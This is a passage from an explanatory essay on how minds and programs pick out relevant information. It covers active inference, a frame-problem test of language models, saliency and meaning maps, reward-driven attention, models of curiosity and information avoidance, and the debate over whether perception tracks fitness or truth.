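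One difficulty is that a reliable signal can be irrelevant. The driver may see the stitching on her steering wheel perfectly, but it doesn't help her take the bend. *Memory formation as selection*, an account of how memories form, explicitly distinguishes a signal's precision, meaning how reliable it is, from how much it matters. A defender of the model can add the driver's goals to it as outcomes she strongly expects, such as staying on the road, so that errors that threaten those outcomes count for more. But somebody has to put the goals in, just as the experimenters had to set the value of each mushroom.

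Reynolds also raises the difficulty of explaining where new ideas come from. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes sees a ventilation shaft and suspects that the killer was a snake. Holmes could use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to work out how much the shaft should raise his confidence that a snake was the killer, but only once he had thought of a snake. Reynolds argues that people find such ideas partly through their bodies and skills, which give them a practical sense of what a snake or a person can do. This may well help, but it doesn't yet explain how Holmes thought of the snake.

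The mathematics also fits too many things. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, point out that it can describe two pendulums as drawing conclusions about each other, although nothing is relevant to a pendulum. They still defend active inference for systems that choose actions by their expected results, and cite a simulated bacterium that learned to move towards food. They use biology to explain why the food matters. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so its surroundings are never neutral to it. This works well for a bacterium but helps much less with a passer-by deciding whether to say "3:08" or "ten past three", because she will survive either way. Kiverstein and colleagues hope to extend the idea to habits, which also keep themselves going, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to build the formal models.

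*What active inference still can't do* (October 2025) judges a new account that claims to solve the relevance problem, along with earlier attempts based on active inference, to be "explanatorily inadequate". It adds that every other framework in cognitive science has failed too. The difficulties above support at least the first of these judgments. Predictive processing, like the formula for the value of information, gives an exact rule for weighing evidence once we know the possibilities and the goals, but the relevance problem is largely about how a mind comes to consider those possibilities.

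### What language models show

Dreyfus criticised programs that followed explicit rules about facts, but left open whether another kind of program might do better. Language models are a good test of this because nobody wrote them a rule for deciding what is relevant.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the frame problem into a short exercise and gave it to 13 models. The model plays a city guide and reads ten facts about the city, including that children are playing in the square, a block of flats could collapse at any moment, mimosa is in bloom in the park, and trains are running late. A visitor wants to walk to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. It then learns that the path near the café has closed and that the visitor wants to go on to a museum by train, which makes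 the late trains relevant.

Each model did the exercise five times, and ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 did best with an average of 53.6, followed by ChatGPT-4o itself with 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash with 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 41.0. Newer models have since replaced all four. The small open models averaged 28 at most, and Phi-1 scored 0 every time. Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the ability to give meaningful and stable responses to the problem.

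The exercise supports a weaker conclusion, that the larger models could sort a short list sensibly and sort it differently when the goal changed. That is more than Dennett's robots could do, but the exercise gives the model ten facts, and the frame problem is hard because nobody gives us a list. It also gives no map, so a model can't know whether the unsafe flats are near the library. A single language model graded all the answers, including its own, although Oka hid the models' names. No human scored the answers, and Oka ran no significance tests because there were so few trials. Some of those trials were repeats, since Phi-3 and the TinyLlama models gave word-for-word the same answer all five times.

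Tests with definite right answers reveal mistakes much closer to the original problem. *ProRAC* (2025) had language models reason about sequences of actions, and classified some of their errors under the old problems of logic. Models sometimes failed to track which objects an action had changed, missed an indirect effect, as the first robot did with the bomb, or overlooked a condition that an action requires. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so such errors may now be more or less common. But they show that a model can write sensibly about what matters and still lose track of an object, such as a spoon in a cup.

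Long tasks make the problem harder. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and its record of what it has done can grow too long to be useful. Suppose an agent is arranging a trip, and the traveller mentions a nut allergy in her first message. The allergy is irrelevant to the flights and the hotel, but it matters two hundred steps later, when the agent orders her dinner. If the agent shortens its record before then, it has to predict which details will be relevant before its later steps are settled.

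*Beyond Memory* (2026), a paper about agents that keep an explicit record of their beliefs, and *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a paper about bad decisions by agents, both cite recent methods for compressing an agent's history. One of those methods learns when to compress. So developers are treating the choice of what to keep as a problem that needs work. This is only indirect evidence about how well agents choose, and a count of how often they drop something that later matters would be much better.

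Other developers try to leave the agent less to work out for itself. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) blames many failures in long tasks, such as breaking the constraints of a medical schedule, on the lack of an explicit description of the problem, and proposes writing one before the reasoning starts. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) recommends that engineers structure the situations in which an agent interacts with the world instead of trying to control its internal reasoning. This is a sensible way to build a reliable product, but it means that the engineer has done part of the selecting, much as Hayes did when he chose the categories for his machine.

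AI agents are programs, so if they could pick out what matters in unfamiliar situations as reliably as people do, without an engineer's help beforehand, Fodor's barrier would look much less fundamental. Jaeger and colleagues could still call this mimicry, but they would have to explain what it lacked.

A trained model that picks out what is relevant would still not give us an explanation of relevance. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve, and the result is no easier to read as a rule than an experienced doctor's judgement. Models also rely on human judgements of relevance, because they learn from text whose writers had already left out nearly everything irrelevant. A recipe gives the oven's temperature but not its colour. A model trained on millions of recipes can learn to do the same without anyone working out how the cooks decided what to include.

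## What people notice and what they choose to find out

People constantly select information without a general solution to the relevance problem. They notice some of the things in front of them and choose to find out some of the things they don't know. Psychologists have formulas for both processes, but neither process reliably picks out useful information. People notice bright advertisements they don't need, and some leave medical results unopened. A program that showed people whatever they would notice or want to know would therefore not reliably give them useful information.

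### How a program finds what stands out

The eye sees fine detail only in a small area at the centre of its view, so people constantly have to choose where to look next. One theory is that they look first at whatever is most salient. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a program, based on this theory, that predicts where attention will go in a colour photograph from the image alone.

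The program starts by making a series of copies of the photograph, each more blurred and half as wide as the one before. It then compares a fine copy with a coarse one at every point, to find out whether the point differs from its surroundings. For brightness, the calculation is:

contrast = |brightness in the fine copy − brightness in the coarse copy|

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a lamp at 0.9 on a wall at 0.2 has a contrast of about 0.7, while an equally bright patch on a wall at 0.9 has a contrast of 0. This contrast is called a *centre-surround* difference, and many neurons in the eye and visual cortex respond in a similar way.

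The program uses six pairs of fine and coarse copies of the photograph to detect both small and large things that stand out. This gives six maps for brightness. Another 12 maps show contrasts between red and green or between blue and yellow, and 24 show where edges run in a different direction from the edges around them, for a total of 42 *feature maps*.

Itti and colleagues *normalise* each map before adding the maps up, because otherwise something that stands out in only a few of them could disappear among weak signals from the rest. They rescale each map so that its values run from 0 to a fixed maximum M, work out the average m of all its peaks except the highest, and multiply the whole map by (M − m)².

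Suppose M is 10 and the photograph shows an orange phone box in a grey street. In a colour map, the phone box scores 10 and the other peaks average 2, so the program multiplies the map by 64. In an edge map, one window scores 10 and dozens of others average 9, so the program multiplies the map by 1. The phone box now counts for far more than any of the windows.

The program adds up the maps for each kind of feature, normalises the three totals and averages them. The result is a *saliency map*, with one number for each place in the photograph. Attention goes to the place with the highest number. The program then suppresses that place for 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time, so attention moves to the next highest.

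The program reproduces some well-known facts about human vision. If one bar in a display has a unique colour, the program goes to that bar first, however many others there are. If the target is the only red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, the search takes longer the more bars there are, as it does for people. In photographs, most of the places the program picked contained things like faces, vehicles and buildings. It also found traffic signs quickly, although Itti and colleagues had not designed it to.

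But the program's only input is the photograph, so it can't account for what the viewer wants. Suppose Anna and Tom are in a station where a bright orange advertisement hangs beside the departures board. Anna needs her platform number and Tom needs the toilets. The program produces the same map for both, and the map probably highlights the advertisement. The program does better with traffic signs, partly because somebody chose their colours so that drivers would notice them. In UC Davis' *Visual Attention Drawn to Meaning, Not What Stands Out*, the psychologist John Henderson says that attention can't work purely by salience, because otherwise we would constantly be distracted.

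### Adding goals and past rewards

Researchers therefore often use a *priority map*, in which the number for each place also depends on the viewer's goals and experience. A simple version would be:

priority = w₁ × salience + w₂ × match with the goal + w₃ × past reward

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. Itti and colleagues mention an earlier model that added goals by giving more weight to the features of what the viewer is looking for. If the viewer were looking for a red suitcase, for example, the model would give more weight to the maps for red.

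Suppose Anna often buys a pastry at the station, and all three weights are 1:

| | Salience | Match with the goal | Past reward | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Departures board | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Bakery sign | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

She looks at the departures board first. If she is tired and the weight on her goal falls to 0.5, the board's priority drops to 8 and she looks at the bakery sign instead.

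Goals and knowledge can guide the eyes almost immediately. *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people searched photographs for a chimney. Their first eye movement went to the roof of a house, where a chimney ought to be. People can grasp what kind of scene it is within about a third of a second, soon enough to affect where they look next.

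A priority map comes closer to representing usefulness than a saliency map does, but it helps only if the viewer knows roughly what to look for. Anna knows what a platform number looks like, but not that a small taped-up notice says her train leaves from another station today. The notice is more useful to her than anything else in view, but it isn't salient, doesn't look like a platform number and has never brought her a reward, so its priority is close to 0. A modeller could give it a high score for matching her goal, but only after working out that it matters to her.

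### Colours that used to pay

Past rewards can also draw a person's attention away from their current goal. In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) trained 26 people to find a red or green target among shapes of other colours and report the direction of a line inside it. For half the participants, a correct answer usually earned 5 cents if the target was red and 1 cent if it was green, and for the other half these amounts were reversed.

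After 1,008 rounds the payments stopped and the task changed. Participants now had to find the one shape that differed from five others, and the experimenters told them to ignore colour. The target was never red or green, but in half of the rounds one of the other shapes was. People took 665 milliseconds on average when there was no red or green shape, 673 when there was one in the low-reward colour, and 681 when there was one in the high-reward colour.

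The 16-millisecond delay is small, but neither salience nor the current goal can explain it, because the red and green shapes were no more salient than the rest and looking at them didn't help with the task. Another group showed a 15-millisecond delay after only 240 rounds of training with doubled rewards. When 19 of these 24 people came back between 4 and 21 days later, the delay persisted, at 16 milliseconds.

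To test whether the delay came from a habit of looking for red and green rather than from the money, Anderson and colleagues trained ten more people for a flat fee. They found no delay, but ten people are too few to rule out habit. *Value-based attention capture* (2020) found evidence that colours people had only searched for could also catch their attention later, though less strongly than colours that had earned money.

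A neater way to deal with habit is to use a colour that people never had to search for, as Le Pelley and colleagues did in *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* (2016). A coloured shape signalled how much participants could win in that round, but it was never the target, so looking at it could only delay the answer that earned the money. Colours that signalled a large reward still slowed people down.

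Psychologists used to divide attention into attention directed by goals and attention drawn by salient things. Massa, Crotty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture* that these results don't fit fully into either category, because they depend on what a person has selected before. The explanation is still unsettled, and *Visual attention* (2026), a review of the field, includes the effect among its continuing topics of debate.

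In a stable world, past reward is a fairly good guide to usefulness. If berries of a certain colour were good to eat yesterday, they are worth noticing today. A record of past rewards goes out of date when the situation or the goal changes, but it can also adjust. In a companion study, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011), Anderson and colleagues used distractors that were also salient, and the extra effect of past reward faded over several hundred unpaid rounds.

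The record may also be one-sided. *Value-based attention capture* found no evidence that colours linked to losing money caught attention afterwards. This would be odd if attention followed usefulness, because avoiding a five-cent loss is as useful as gaining five cents.

### Meaning maps

In 2017 Henderson and Taylor Hayes proposed that people look mainly at the parts of a scene that mean something to them. To test this, they cut photographs into small overlapping circles and showed each circle on its own to people online, who rated how "informative or recognizable" it was. They averaged and smoothed the ratings to make a *meaning map* that they could compare with a saliency map. The meaning map was better than a simple saliency model called GBVS at predicting where other people looked.

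Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models in *Meaning maps and saliency models based on deep convolutional neural networks* (2021). They recorded the eye movements of 20 students, who viewed each photograph for seven seconds. They then scored how closely each map matched where the students had looked in 36 ordinary scenes, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Map | What the prediction uses | Median correlation |
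|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze II | Complex features from a network that recognises objects, fitted to human gaze | 0.83 |
| Meaning map | People's ratings of small circles | 0.77 |
| AWS | Simple features such as colours and edges | 0.73 |
| ICF | Brightness and contrast, fitted to human gaze | 0.68 |
| GBVS | Simple features such as colours and edges | 0.62 |

The meaning maps beat GBVS again, but they lost to DeepGaze II and were not reliably better than AWS. If meaning guides the eyes and meaning maps measure meaning, the maps should have beaten every model that uses only visual features.

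Pedziwiatr and colleagues then changed one object in each scene, for example replacing a hairbrush on a bathroom sink with a shoe. The students looked more at the objects that didn't belong, so meaning did affect where they looked. But neither the meaning maps nor DeepGaze II predicted any more attention to the shoe than to the hairbrush. Pedziwiatr and colleagues suggested that both were picking up complex visual features, which usually occur in the same places as meaningful things.

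Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes*, replied that the raters had seen each circle without the rest of the scene, so the maps couldn't show whether an object belonged there. They had designed the maps this way because ordinary saliency models also ignore the wider context. They added that two maps can both miss the shoe for different reasons. They also pointed out that the ratings changed when they asked raters whether the objects in the same circles could be grasped, although the visual features were the same.

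They are right that a shared failure doesn't show that two maps measure the same thing. The experiment with new instructions is good evidence that raters can judge more than visual features. It is weaker evidence about the original maps, because the wording of the original instruction, "informative or recognizable", is so vague. In *There is no evidence that Meaning Maps capture semantic information* (2021), Pedziwiatr and colleagues answered that a rater could follow this instruction by looking for complex visual features, since these often indicate a recognisable object in the circle. They conceded that the title of their first paper could have been more nuanced.

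Showing raters the whole scene does not fix the problem. Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2022) tested maps made this way in *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*. Raters considered objects that didn't belong less meaningful, although people look at them more. Apparently people look again at a shoe on a sink because it is surprising, even though it means little.

Both sides agree that the original maps don't capture what is important to a particular viewer, which is the point that matters most for usefulness. Henderson and colleagues list several things the maps leave out, including the viewer's task and the importance of water to a thirsty person or of a spider to someone who fears spiders. A map without these can describe what people in general look at, but not what would help Anna. A meaning map also relies on people to judge meaning, so it doesn't give a program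 a way to work it out by itself.

DeepGaze II predicts where people look with a high correlation of 0.83, but it doesn't explain why they look there. Models developed since 2021 may predict even better. DeepGaze II's developers fitted it to records of human gaze, so it could learn that people look at certain features without representing their reasons. With the shoe, those features no longer matched the reasons, but the model's predictions didn't change. The students also had no task except to look carefully, so the photographs had no particular use for them. Swapping objects or giving viewers different tasks would reveal more about why people look where they do than another small improvement in predictions for ordinary photographs.

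### Curiosity and the information gap

People notice only some of what is in view, but they also look for information they don't have. In an influential account, *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), the economist George Loewenstein argued that we become curious when we notice an *information gap*, a difference between what we know and what we want to know. In his view, the gap feels unpleasant, rather like hunger, and we look for the answer to get rid of the feeling.

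A little knowledge can make people more curious. In Loewenstein's example, someone who knows the capitals of three American states is likely to think of herself as knowing three capitals. Someone who knows 47 is more likely to think of herself as not knowing three, and so to be more curious about the ones she is missing. Yet those three are probably no more useful to her than the 47 missing capitals would be to the first person.

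One way to measure a gap in knowledge is to count the bits of uncertainty an answer would remove. By this measure, if Anna and Tom assign the same probability to rain, a perfect forecast fills an equally large gap for both, even though only Anna can use it.

Some evidence suggests that people follow this measure. In *Episodic curiosity for avoiding asteroids* (2019), people made choices in a game and could ask whether they had been right. They asked more often when the answer would tell them more, and most asked more often when they were more likely to hear that they had been wrong. Only one participant seemed to look mainly for confirmation. But most of the variation in how often people asked came from differences between them, which the study couldn't explain.

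Loewenstein's information gap depends on what a person wants to know as well as what she is uncertain about. Anna doesn't know the middle names of the other people on her train, but she isn't curious about them. Accounting for what people want to know makes the idea more realistic but harder to calculate, because somebody first has to say which questions matter to Anna.

She also has to notice a gap in her knowledge before she can be curious about it. Her neighbour's news about the new bus outside her door was useful, but she had never wondered whether there was one. Other people can also make us curious on purpose. A headline such as "The one food this doctor never eats" makes readers curious about something they hadn't been thinking about, even if they will never use the answer.

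### Three reasons for wanting to know

In 2020 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a model that includes usefulness as one of three motives. Before deciding whether to find something out, people estimate what they would learn. They then consider whether it would help them act, whether they would feel better knowing it than not knowing it, and whether it concerns something they often think about. The model combines these in a weighted sum:

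V = w₁ × A + w₂ × F + w₃ × T

A is how useful the information would be for action, F is how much better the person would feel knowing than not knowing, and T is how often she thinks about the subject. Each can be negative. The higher V is, the more she wants to know, and if V is low enough, she will avoid finding out.

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the model in five studies with 543 people. Each participant rated, from −3 to +3, how much they wanted to know each of 40 pieces of information, such as whether they had a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. They also rated how useful the information would be, how they would feel if they knew it, how they would feel if they never knew it, and how often they thought about the subject. F is the feeling rating for knowing minus the feeling rating for never knowing.

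Kelly and Sharot then estimated the weights from the answers. In this table, each weight is how far the wish to know rises, on average, when a rating goes up by one point:

| Subject | People | Use in action | Effect on feelings | Frequency of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How friends and family rate your character | 80 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Finance | 122 | 0.266 | 0.094 | 0.154 |
| Health | 116 | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.096 |

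Suppose Anna has a letter with the result of a genetic test for a serious disease. Doctors can treat the disease if they catch it early, so she rates the result +3 for usefulness. She expects to feel much worse if she opens the letter, so F is −3. She thinks about the disease fairly often, so T is +2. Kelly and Sharot measured ratings from each person's own average, and for simplicity we can suppose that Anna's averages are all 0. With the weights for health, we get:

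V = 0.229 × 3 + 0.090 × (−3) + 0.096 × 2 ≈ 0.61

She therefore wants to know this result more than most things about her health, and will probably open the letter. If there were no treatment and she rated the result −3 for usefulness, V would fall to about −0.77 and she would be much more likely to leave the letter closed.

The weights differ between people too. Suppose Tom has the same letter and gives the same ratings, but cares more about his feelings than about what he could do, so his first two weights are swapped. For him, V is 0.27 − 0.69 + 0.19, or about −0.23. The result is just as useful to him, but he wants to know it less than usual. This may partly explain why about half of the people in an earlier survey cited by Kelly and Sharot did not want to know whether they had a genetic predisposition to cancer.

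All three motives helped to predict people's answers in every subject. In the first study, the full model also fitted better than 13 alternatives, including models that left out a motive or added how confident people were about what they would learn. The one exception in the later studies came when people in the second study returned after three weeks, and one of the two standard measures of fit slightly favoured a model without usefulness. Kelly and Sharot advise caution about this result because the other measure and the other experiments favoured the full model.

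Most people relied more on one motive than on the others, but which one depended on the subject. Usefulness was the strongest motive for 58% of people when the questions were about health, but for only 20% in the first study, where the questions were about character. The weight people gave each motive was only moderately stable over time. For questions about finance, the weight a person gave to how often she thought about the subject hardly predicted the weight she gave it three weeks later.

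These studies are good evidence that people care about more than usefulness when they decide what to find out. But they recorded only what people said they wanted to know, and someone who ticks "definitely want to know" may still not open a real letter containing the information. Participants also gave their ratings just after saying what they wanted to know, so some may have rated information as useful to seem consistent.

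The main limitation for our question is that A is itself a judgement of usefulness. Kelly and Sharot asked people how useful the information would be. The formula can predict how usefulness combines with other motives, but we can't use it to work out which information is useful. A also measures only how useful the person expects the information to be. If Anna wrongly believes that the disease has no treatment, she will rate the result as useless when it could save her life.

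The third motive is not very settled either. *Three diverse motives for information sharing* (2024) used a similar model but replaced how often people think about a subject with uncertainty. This fits a little awkwardly with Kelly and Sharot's finding that adding people's confidence did not improve their model. The 2024 study compared how people choose information for themselves and for others. In its first experiment, people who gave more weight to uncertainty for themselves also gave it more weight when telling others (a correlation of 0.75). For usefulness the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance.

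### Paying for useless facts and avoiding useful ones

In decision theory, information that can't change a choice has no value, and free information that might improve one is always worth having, at least under the conditions of Good's theorem. People sometimes seek the first kind and avoid the second.

In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Daniel Bennett and colleagues gave 80 people lotteries with real money. Before each result, participants could pay to learn early whether they had won. Paying didn't change their chances, and they would soon learn the result anyway, but many gave up some of their winnings to find out sooner. Bennett and colleagues explained this with a model in which people dislike staying uncertain and will pay more to avoid a longer wait.

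Russell Golman, David Hagmann and Loewenstein reviewed the opposite behaviour in *Information Avoidance* (2017), where people know that information is available and free but choose not to look. Some investors check their portfolios less often when the market is falling, although this may be when they most need to make decisions. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease, which has no cure, decline a genetic test that could help them plan their lives.

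Both kinds of behaviour may be useful in a broader sense, even if they seem irrational. The gambler gets relief from suspense, and the investor protects his mood. Somebody who refuses to hear how her friends rate her intelligence may be protecting her idea of herself. Bennett and colleagues suggest that wanting information, even when it is useless in a laboratory game, may help people in ordinary life, where what they learn often turns out to matter later.

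Some evidence supports the reply about mood. *People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes* (2022) reports that people in a gambling task became happier and less uncertain, and made better bets, when they asked for information and received it. A model based on people's own estimates of how information would affect them also predicted their choices better than one based on objective features of the gamble. So people seem able to foresee some effects of finding something out. But they may have been happier partly because they asked when they expected good news. We also can't infer much from this task about a medical result, where a person may feel better for avoiding it now and suffer for it years later.

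The broader sense of "useful" can fit whatever people do, so a theory that relies on it doesn't predict any particular choice. If Anna opens the letter, the result was useful for action. If she leaves it closed, ignorance was useful for her mood. If she opens it even though there is no treatment, knowing was useful for her sense of who she is, or for some later decision nobody has thought of yet.

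We can still test the separate claims, provided we measure mood or learning independently and say beforehand what we expect. If people pay for early lottery results because they dislike suspense, they should pay less when the wait is shorter. If they pay out of a habit that usually helps them learn, they should gradually stop after many rounds in which the information never helps, much as the effect of old rewards on attention faded. Identity is harder to test because we can't easily measure how much a fact threatens a person's idea of herself without looking at whether she avoids it.

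Even if all of these benefits are real, there is no agreed way to add them up. Earlier treatment and a week without worry are both worth something to Anna, but the weights that Kelly and Sharot estimated show only how much each motive affected people's answers, not how much it should count. A doctor who wanted to help Anna would not decide by looking up how strongly most people avoid bad news.

It is clearer to keep the original sense of "useful" and say that people also value information for other reasons. The early lottery result is then valuable to the gambler but not useful, and the letter about a treatable disease is useful to Anna even if she dreads it. This narrower sense leaves out some things people reasonably want, such as knowing how a good story ends. But it lets us say that somebody was curious about the wrong thing, or avoided something she needed to know.

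## Whether people keep truth and usefulness apart

People may mix usefulness with truth when they perceive and judge things, even though the two are easy to define separately. If they do, a program trained on their answers will probably learn the same mixture.

### The case for perceiving payoffs

Vision scientists usually assume that natural selection favours accurate perception, since an animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit may be killed. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman disagrees. According to his *interface theory*, our senses evolved to guide us towards whatever helps us survive and reproduce, and what they show us may be nothing like the world itself. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where two files can appear in the same folder but be stored in different parts of the disk.

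Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch best in moderately salty water. Suppose there are 11 levels of salt, and the frog sees every pool as either red or green. With a set of payoffs from their paper, we can compare two ways of assigning the colours:

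| Salt level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for eggs | 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Colours show payoff | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green | red | red | red |
| Colours show quantity | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green | green | green | green |

The frog has to choose between two pools, each equally likely to have any level of salt. It picks the pool whose colour is better on average, or picks at random if both look the same. It can expect about 13.6 points if the colours show payoff and about 11.9 if they show quantity. Moving the dividing line between fresh and salty would not raise the second figure. A frog that sees payoff can't tell the freshest water from the saltiest, but this doesn't matter for laying eggs because both are equally bad.

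The result depends on the payoff peaking in the middle. If saltier water were always better, colours that showed payoff would show quantity as well. Hoffman and his colleagues argue that such peaks are common, since an animal can have too much or too little water, salt or oxygen. They add that payoffs which only rise or only fall are a tiny fraction of all possible payoffs. If all 11 levels had different payoffs, for example, only two of the roughly 40 million possible orderings would rise or fall steadily. But this count is weak evidence about nature, where similar amounts of salt usually have similar effects, and the examples of water and oxygen are better evidence. A companion paper, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), extends the question to other kinds of structure in experience, such as symmetry.

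### The theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a 2017 preprint that a journal published in 2021, turned the argument into a theorem. In their game, two animals take turns choosing a territory. They can't observe a territory directly, but receive one of a limited number of signals from it. Both animals know how common each state of the world is, how likely it is to produce each signal, and what it is worth. They use this knowledge differently:

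- The *truth* strategy finds the most probable state behind each signal, then chooses the signal whose most probable state is worth most.
- The *fitness-only* strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced each signal, weighted by their probabilities, then chooses the signal with the highest average.

In the preprint's example, a rare food is worth 20 points and two common foods are worth 4 and 3. The first signal's most likely source is the food worth 4, and the second signal's is the food worth 3, so the truth animal chooses the first signal. But the rare food is behind the second signal one time in five, compared with one time in 13 for the first. The second signal is worth 6.6 points on average and the first is worth 5, so the fitness-only animal does better by choosing the second.

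The fitness-only animal always chooses the highest average payoff, so the truth animal can at best equal it. If animals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, the fitness-only strategy takes over whenever the two strategies prefer different signals. According to the theorem, the probability that it takes over, across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, is at least:

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

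Here n is the number of signals. The probability is at least 1/3 with four signals and 98% with 101.

This formula may be unreliable. The preprint derives it by counting the ways the two animals' choices could coincide, as if the choices were unrelated, although both depend on the same probabilities and payoffs. The formula also applies only when the signals are vague. If each signal could come from only one state, the two animals would always make the same choice, however many signals there were.

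A more serious objection is that the truth strategy loses because it ignores its own uncertainty and treats the most probable state as certain. The fitness-only animal, which is the ideal decision-maker from the formula for the value of information, uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable every state is. This works only if its probabilities are accurate, so it has to know a good deal about the world. Worden (2024), in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, similarly argues that the fittest way to choose actions follows an equation resembling Bayes' theorem, and that fitness therefore depends on truth.

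Prakash and colleagues reply that they gave both animals probabilities about the world only to compare the strategies on equal terms. They think perception involves no inference about an objective world, so the abstract of the published version (2021) presents the theorem as a consequence of assuming that perception does involve such inference. But the theorem counts only against the view that perception settles on the single most probable state and ignores the rest, and a scientist can believe that perception tracks the world without holding this view.

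### When one sense serves several goals

The frog also has to eat, and in Berke and colleagues' example the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. If food is worth 20 points at the lowest level of salt and 2 points less at each level above it, the frog whose colours show the payoff for eggs does no better than chance when choosing where to eat, because its red and green pools are equally salty on average. It can expect 10 points, while the frog whose colours show the quantity of salt can expect about 12.2. Over one choice about eggs and one about food, the second frog is slightly ahead, with 24.05 points to 23.55.

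Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), found a much larger advantage in a model based on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. In the model, a weak smell is best on dark trees and a strong smell on light ones. The beetle has four signals for smell and sees bark colour separately. If the signals rank smells by strength, the beetle can choose the weakest on dark trees and the strongest on light ones, for an average payoff of 0.66 out of 1. If the signals represent payoff for both kinds of tree at once, the average is only 0.44, because a signal for "good smell" doesn't distinguish a smell that is good on dark bark from one that is good on light bark.

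Martínez began by reproducing Hoffman's result in the same kind of model. With a single payoff that peaked in the middle, signals that showed payoff averaged 0.67, and signals that kept the true order averaged 0.48. With two kinds of tree, signals that kept the true order did better once the two best smells were more than about 0.15 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

Berke and colleagues tested more goals by simulating evolution. Each simulation started with 1,000 agents that randomly coloured each of 11 amounts of a resource red or green. The agents made 100 choices per generation, and those that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their colours with occasional mutations. The agents always knew which goal applied, but had to use the same colours for every goal. Berke and colleagues called a colouring accurate if all the red amounts were smaller than all the green ones, or the other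 way round. They left out payoffs that only rose or only fell with the amount, because those would trivially favour accuracy.

After 1,500 generations with one goal, the most common colouring was inaccurate in 92% of simulations, much as Hoffman would predict. It was accurate in 12% of simulations with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The goals in these simulations were random, so many were similar. When Berke and colleagues instead chose two goals whose payoffs hardly overlapped, accurate colours won in every simulation. When the payoffs overlapped by about half, accurate colours won in 91%.

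So the two sides mostly disagree about how many purposes one representation has to serve, and how different those purposes are. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint, states the condition exactly. For two states of the world, v and w, it averages over all the tasks an animal faces:

D(v, w) = average of (f(v) − f(w))²

f(v) is the value of state v for a particular task, and common or important tasks count for more in the average. If D is greater than 0, the two states differ in value for some task that matters, and an animal with enough signals should give them different ones. If D is 0, the animal can use the same signal for both without doing worse at any task that matters. Hoffman's frog is the case with only one task. As the tasks become more varied, more pairs of states need separate signals, until the animal represents every difference that matters to any task. Blackwell's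 theorem is a similar result about information sources. One source can replace another for every purpose only if the other is a garbled copy of it.

The condition assumes that perception stays the same when the goal changes. If pools looked different to a frog when it was hungry than when it was about to lay eggs, the frog could have a separate set of misleading colours for each goal. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception doesn't change with goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Goals and past rewards do change what people attend to, but that is different from changing how a thing looks once they attend to it. Psychologists still disagree about how far goals can affect perception itself, and Berke and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on perception staying the same across goals.

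They also conclude that humans, who have many goals, perceive the world as it is. The simulations don't support so strong a conclusion, because an "accurate" agent with two colours can tell only whether an amount is above or below a threshold, and nobody in these studies measured human perception. The simulations do seem to counter the claim that natural selection must favour perceiving payoffs. They make it plausible that we perceive how much water is in a glass separately from how much we want it, because we use the same eyes when we are thirsty and when we are washing up.

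### What people call true when they know the facts

Even if people perceive quantities accurately, they may not judge statements about them by accuracy alone. Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* by showing people a claim together with the facts, so that nobody had to guess how accurate the claim was.

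Their first study had 672 participants from a nationally representative sample of American Republicans and Democrats. Each participant read six scientific findings, each paired with an invented news report. One finding was that between 4.7% and 13.2% of maternal deaths worldwide are due to unsafe abortion. The report on it said that abortion was killing mothers and that up to 13.2% of maternal deaths were due to it. Every report followed logically from its finding but had a political slant. Participants said whether each report was true or false, and rated from 1 to 5 how far the news outlet was trying to mislead its audience.

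The more participants thought an outlet was trying to mislead, the less likely they were to call its report true (a correlation of −0.56). The pattern held among Republicans and Democrats, for every outlet and for every report. But some participants may have first decided that a report was false and concluded from this that the outlet meant to mislead. Because of an error, the part of the study that varied the outlets couldn't settle which judgement came first.

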